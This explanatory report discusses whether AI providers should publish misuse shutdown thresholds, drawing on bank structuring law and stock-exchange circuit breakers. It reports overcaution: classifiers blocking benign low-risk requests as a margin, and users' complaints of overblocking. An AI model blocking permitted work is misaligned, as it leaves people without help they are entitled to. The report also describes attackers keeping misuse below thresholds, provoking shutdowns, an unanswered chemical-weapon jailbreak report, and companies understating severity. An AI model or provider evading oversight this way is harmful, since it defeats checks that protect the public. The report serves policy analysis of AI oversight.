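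Congress made structuring a crime in the 1980s, when drug traffickers in Miami were sending groups of people from bank to bank with small deposits. Lincoln Daily News reports that the Justice Department prosecuted 1,126 people for it between 2009 and 2014. These prosecutions leave little doubt that some people adjust to a limit once they know it, though they cannot show how many others split their deposits without being caught.

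The public $10,000 limit is still useful because banks also apply a second rule, which depends on judgement and intent. The man's deposits attracted attention because they were so close to the limit, and several banks reported him. A jury convicted him on nearly 60 charges. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* explains that a bank may have to report split deposits as suspicious even when none of them is large enough for the ordinary report. WTOP's *If You Deposit a Lot of Cash, Does Your Bank Report It* (2021) notes that splitting deposits to avoid the report is illegal even if the customer earned the money honestly.

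Criminals also have other ways to hide cash. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a study of ten years of banks' suspicious activity reports, finds a statistically significant rise in structuring after many cash businesses closed in spring 2020. It suggests that criminals had been mixing illegal cash with these businesses' takings and turned to structuring when they no longer could. If so, the published limit was only one influence on how they deposited money. The evidence is indirect because the reports record bankers' suspicions.

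An attacker might keep each act of misuse small, hoping that the provider would never count enough harm to close the AI service. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) shows how small harms can stay below a threshold. The paper develops eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and tests them on ten cases. People used Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. Each image might rate as a minor or moderate harm, so a rule that judges incidents one at a time could miss the total.

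Those users were not coordinating or trying to stay below any threshold. Gomez and colleagues mention that somebody could use a detailed analysis of such gaps to exploit them, but they judge this risk low because the rules they examined are already public. The more specific danger, that attackers would split up their misuse to prevent a shutdown, is an inference from banking.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) remedies this in finance by requiring firms to count computer incidents together when they share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues want the same rule for AI, where SB 53 still counts each incident separately.

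The comparison with cash deposits is weaker for a whole service than for one account. A depositor controls the size of his own deposits, but an attacker controls only part of the misuse that a provider counts across all its users. One careful attacker cannot keep the total below the threshold if others are careless. An attacker who needs the model for one catastrophic act may not care whether the service closes afterwards. Splitting up misuse to stay below a threshold is a much greater worry if a provider publishes how many suspicious requests lead to an account ban, because each attacker controls how many requests he sends from an account.

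### Provoking a shutdown

A stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading automatically when a price moves past a set level. *Circuit Breakers*, by Gomber, Clapham and colleagues, surveyed exchanges around the world in 2016. Of those that responded, 92% published both their thresholds and how they set them. Three gave only general information, withholding details such as the width of the permitted price range so that nobody could trigger a halt on purpose.

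The risk that someone would deliberately trigger an AI shutdown is inferred from those three exchanges, not from a documented case. An extortionist, a rival company or a hostile government might want to shut down a service that hospitals and businesses use. If they knew the trigger, they could try to cause or fake the misuse that would set it off.

How easily a saboteur could trigger a shutdown depends on what the provider counts. A threshold of $1 billion in actual damage is almost useless to a saboteur, who would have to do something worse than interrupt a chatbot to reach it. Complaints and attempted misuse are much easier to produce, so a saboteur might be able to reach the 3% complaint rate in O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case, or exceed Redwood Research's limit of three open FBI investigations.

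The severity scales for jailbreaks could also be exploited, because publishing a jailbreak can raise its rating. If the top rating automatically triggered a shutdown, someone with a sufficiently dangerous jailbreak could close the service by posting it online. A provider can reduce this risk by having people check the evidence before any closure and by trying a narrower measure first.

#### Rushing towards a known limit

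A public limit might also speed up the event it is meant to stop. Traders who expect a trading halt may sell early because they fear they won't be able to sell later, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's stock market in January 2016 is the best-known example of the worry. Under a new circuit breaker, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. The breaker ended trading early on 4 and 7 January, and regulators suspended it after four trading days. Because the two limits were so close, traders had a strong reason to sell as soon as the pause ended. But prices were already falling, so the episode cannot show how much of the selling the breaker caused.

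Findings on what happens after a trading halt are mixed. Gomber and colleagues cite several studies in which prices became more volatile, sometimes in other securities too, and others in which volatility returned to normal. These results concern the effects of stopping trade, so they do not settle whether prices accelerate as they approach a known limit.

An attacker who expected a shutdown might hurry to finish, just as traders might hurry to trade before a share price reaches its limit. However, anyone can watch the price approach that limit, while only the provider knows how much misuse it has counted. Honest customers who rush to save their work also do not add to the misuse, whereas traders who rush can push the price closer to its limit. Publishing the threshold would therefore be less risky than publishing a running total of misuse.

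A saboteur also gains more from provoking a longer shutdown, which is another reason to put a time limit on emergency orders. China's shorter halt lasted 15 minutes, whereas Fable 5 was offline for 18 days.

### Ratings just under the trigger

Developers already have reason to rate jailbreaks leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting that a universal jailbreak succeeded hurts their reputation. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. In its experience, companies listen to its reports but dispute how severe the problems are, and they decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

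A shutdown threshold would add lost revenue to these reasons for understating severity. Suppose a company has promised to close its service if an incident causes $1 billion of damage, and its analysts' estimates run from $900 million to $1.3 billion. Managers would know that choosing an estimate below $1 billion would keep the service open. The AI sources document the incentive to understate severity, but its effect at a shutdown threshold is an inference, since no company has operated one.

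Keeping the threshold secret would not stop a company from rating incidents just below it, because the company always knows its own threshold. Publishing it might even help others detect the practice. Banks noticed the man's deposits because so many fell just below a number they knew. If the ratings were public too, a regulator or journalist could likewise notice a company rating one incident after another just below its threshold.

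A company can also avoid a high rating by not investigating a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. That doesn't show why nobody answered, and he and Gleave allow that safety teams may lack resources. They also cite legal scholars who warned that fear of lawsuits can discourage a developer from recording risks, since the record could help prove negligence.

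Gomez and colleagues observe that developers are often the only ones who can see a dangerous event early but have the least institutional incentive to report it. People who could measure the resulting harm usually cannot see what happened inside the service. Gomez and colleagues conclude that reporting should be mandatory. Mandatory reporting is even more necessary with a shutdown threshold, because a company could otherwise stay below the threshold by not looking for misuse.

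### Lesser harms and a line that ages

A company with a published threshold may come to treat everything below it as acceptable. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet falls below both of SB 53's figures for catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not permit such a breach, and other laws may punish it. But a manager who wants to keep a feature running could point out that the harm is far below the threshold. Experts interviewed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) raised the related concern that thresholds could become a box-ticking exercise. The claim that a company would use a threshold to justify lesser harm goes further than their concern and is partly an inference.

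Publishing several thresholds, each with its own response, would make it harder for staff to dismiss a serious incident merely because it did not justify closing the service. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that some thresholds should lead to stronger risk management instead of an immediate halt. A company could commit to removing a feature at one level of harm, admitting only verified users at a higher one, and shutting down the service only if these measures failed.

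Tom's Hardware notes that a rating of zero for a jailbreak's capability gain will probably mean something different in 2028 than in 2026, because the baseline moves. If a company publishes a shutdown rule based on such ratings, the danger the rule describes can change even if its wording stays the same for years.

A threshold set at a fixed amount of damage can become outdated in another way, because a shutdown may prevent less of that damage as open models catch up. The company could then have to close its service for little benefit. A review date would help, and so would requiring the company to check whether attackers have an easy substitute before it closes the service. The company should also publicly explain each change to the threshold, so that outsiders can tell whether it is correcting a mistake or backing out of its commitment.

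### Predictability, commitment and criticism

Publishing the threshold would give customers some warning of what could interrupt their service. A hospital that knew the conditions for a shutdown could compare providers and decide how much to spend on a backup. It would still need the backup, because it could not predict when a shutdown would happen without seeing how other people are misusing the service.

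Unclear rules also have drawbacks. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment on draft NIST guidance, Schuett, Williams and colleagues warned that companies might become too cautious if they were unsure whether the guidance covered their models. Similarly, a provider that does not know when officials will shut down a service might block far more harmless requests than necessary. Fable 5's users complained that Anthropic overblocked in this way.

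A public promise may also be harder to abandon. Experts in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* doubted that competing companies would stop development after crossing a threshold, and several stressed the importance of legally defined red lines and outside evaluation. Anthropic's record supports their doubts, since the main text of its 2026 policy no longer contains the 2025 commitment to withdraw inadequately protected models. Publishing the commitment did not prevent the change, but it let people outside the company see and debate it, whereas a secret rule could have disappeared unnoticed.

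A common threshold could help regulators treat companies more equally. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes thresholds that outsiders could use to compare companies, that auditors could check and that authorities could eventually enforce. For misuse, the method starts from expected harm. Analysts choose representative scenarios, such as a cyberattack, and separate the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen without it. They then link the added harm to measures such as a model's benchmark scores.

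Schuett and colleagues consider risk estimates too unreliable to determine whether a company should deploy a model. They would use the estimates mainly to set capability thresholds, which testers can check more reliably. Their objection also applies to using risk estimates as an automatic trigger for shutdown, since two companies could estimate the same harm differently. Treating companies equally therefore requires a common estimation method and someone independent to check the results.

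Publication has already made useful criticism possible by letting reviewers find gaps in companies' safety policies that they could not otherwise have identified. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concludes that companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examines a policy that sets its thresholds at "material uplift" to an attacker without specifying how much help counts as material.

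### Publishing part of the rule

A company can publish the kinds of harm that would lead to a shutdown, the evidence it requires and the name of the person who decides, while keeping its detection methods private. An attacker learns very little from knowing that a company will shut down its service if nothing else stops people from getting help with a biological weapon. Knowing exactly which behaviour the company monitors for would be much more useful to them.

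Anthropic took this approach to Fable 5's classifiers in July 2026. It published a list of cyber uses in four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, can be legitimate or criminal depending on who does them and with whose permission.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, mostly help defenders.
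- Benign uses include debugging, installing security updates and analysing malicious software to see how it works.

Anthropic aims to block the first two groups. It said it was publishing the list and its draft severity scale to start a discussion about where the lines should be, and asked for criticism. The list does not include the scores at which the classifiers block a request, and Anthropic also blocks a large share of low-risk requests as a safety margin, so the published categories do not reveal exactly where blocking begins. This protects the safeguard but makes the list less useful to honest programmers, who may find that the classifiers block work Anthropic calls benign.

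*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises setting thresholds well before the point that a company considers intolerable. A shutdown rule could have a similar margin. A company could publish the intolerable point as the latest at which it would act and keep an earlier trigger private. Attackers then could not assume that misuse below the published threshold would not trigger a shutdown.

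#### Exact triggers for the regulator

According to CSSF, Luxembourg's financial regulator, European stock exchanges must report the exact settings of their circuit breakers to their national regulator, which passes them to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). The public must receive at least the principles behind the settings. Schuett and colleagues recommend a similar approach for safety cases, the documents in which AI developers argue that a model is safe enough to release. A developer would publish as much as it could without endangering the public or revealing trade secrets, and give regulators and outside evaluators a fuller version.

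If a company disclosed its shutdown trigger confidentially to a regulator, the regulator could check whether the company had followed its own rule. Customers still could not plan around the exact trigger, and outside experts could not criticise it. The arrangement also depends on the regulator having enough expertise to recognise a badly chosen trigger and being able to keep the trigger secret.

Regulators and exchanges in finance have not settled how much to hide. ESMA drafted rules that would have prevented exchanges from publishing their exact settings. Its Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group objected in *SMSG advice to ESMA on its Third consultation Package* (2024) that EU law requires exchanges to publish the principles but does not forbid them to publish more, as derivatives exchanges commonly do. The federation of European exchanges, FESE, also asks in *ESMA Consultation* to leave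 the choice to each exchange.

The stakeholder group did want to keep confidential how often the exchanges' controls trigger. It feared that the public would misread the number as too high or too low, and that exchanges would then adjust their controls to improve the number rather than to keep markets orderly. An AI company that published its count of near-shutdowns could be tempted to do the same. But the public needs such counts to notice a company that repeatedly rates incidents just below its trigger. A regulator could publish them with an explanation, as the group suggested for exceptional circumstances.

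#### A range instead of a number

A company could also list incidents that would always lead to a shutdown and others that never would, and leave the cases in between to judgement. Schuett and colleagues similarly advised NIST to leave some ambiguity in its definition of a dangerous model, while listing models that it clearly covered and others that it clearly did not.

Publishing a range instead of an exact threshold gives attackers a less precise target, but it leaves the company more discretion. Under commercial pressure, a company will tend to act only at the top of the range, which then becomes the real threshold. Requiring the company to give written reasons whenever misuse falls within the range and it keeps the service open would make it harder to wait until the top.

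### What to disclose about a jailbreak, and when

Researchers who find jailbreaks face a similar choice about what to make public. If they post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, criminals can use it, but if they keep it secret indefinitely, governments and other developers can't learn from them about a weakness that may affect them too.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies keep too much secret. They describe OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, through programs that researchers must apply to join. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and cannot see the criteria the companies use to rate their findings. Anthropic bars participants in its program from discussing even repaired jailbreaks without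 the company's consent.

Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, publish the findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the June shutdown, not to the severity of the risk. Other explanations are possible. For example, instructions for a weapon can remain dangerous after the developer fixes the model.

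Google excludes jailbreaks from its program for reporting security flaws because, it argues, fixing them requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block an entire class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

The proposal separates information by how dangerous it is and when it stops being dangerous. Companies would immediately publish their criteria for a severe jailbreak, in enough detail for an expert to apply them. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed, but would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential. Eventually, an independent clearinghouse would rate reports, notify every affected company and the relevant authorities at the same time, and publish statistics on the number and severity of jailbreaks and how long they took to fix. CERT/CC has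 coordinated reports of software flaws in this way since 1988.

A company could disclose its shutdown threshold on the same timetable. It would publish its criteria in advance but give the exact trigger only to a regulator. After an incident, it would repair the weakness, then disclose the evidence it had used and explain why it had or had not shut down the service. Attackers could gradually infer the trigger from these accounts, so the company would have to revise it from time to time. Customers and critics would have to wait for the full explanation, but they would know that one was due.
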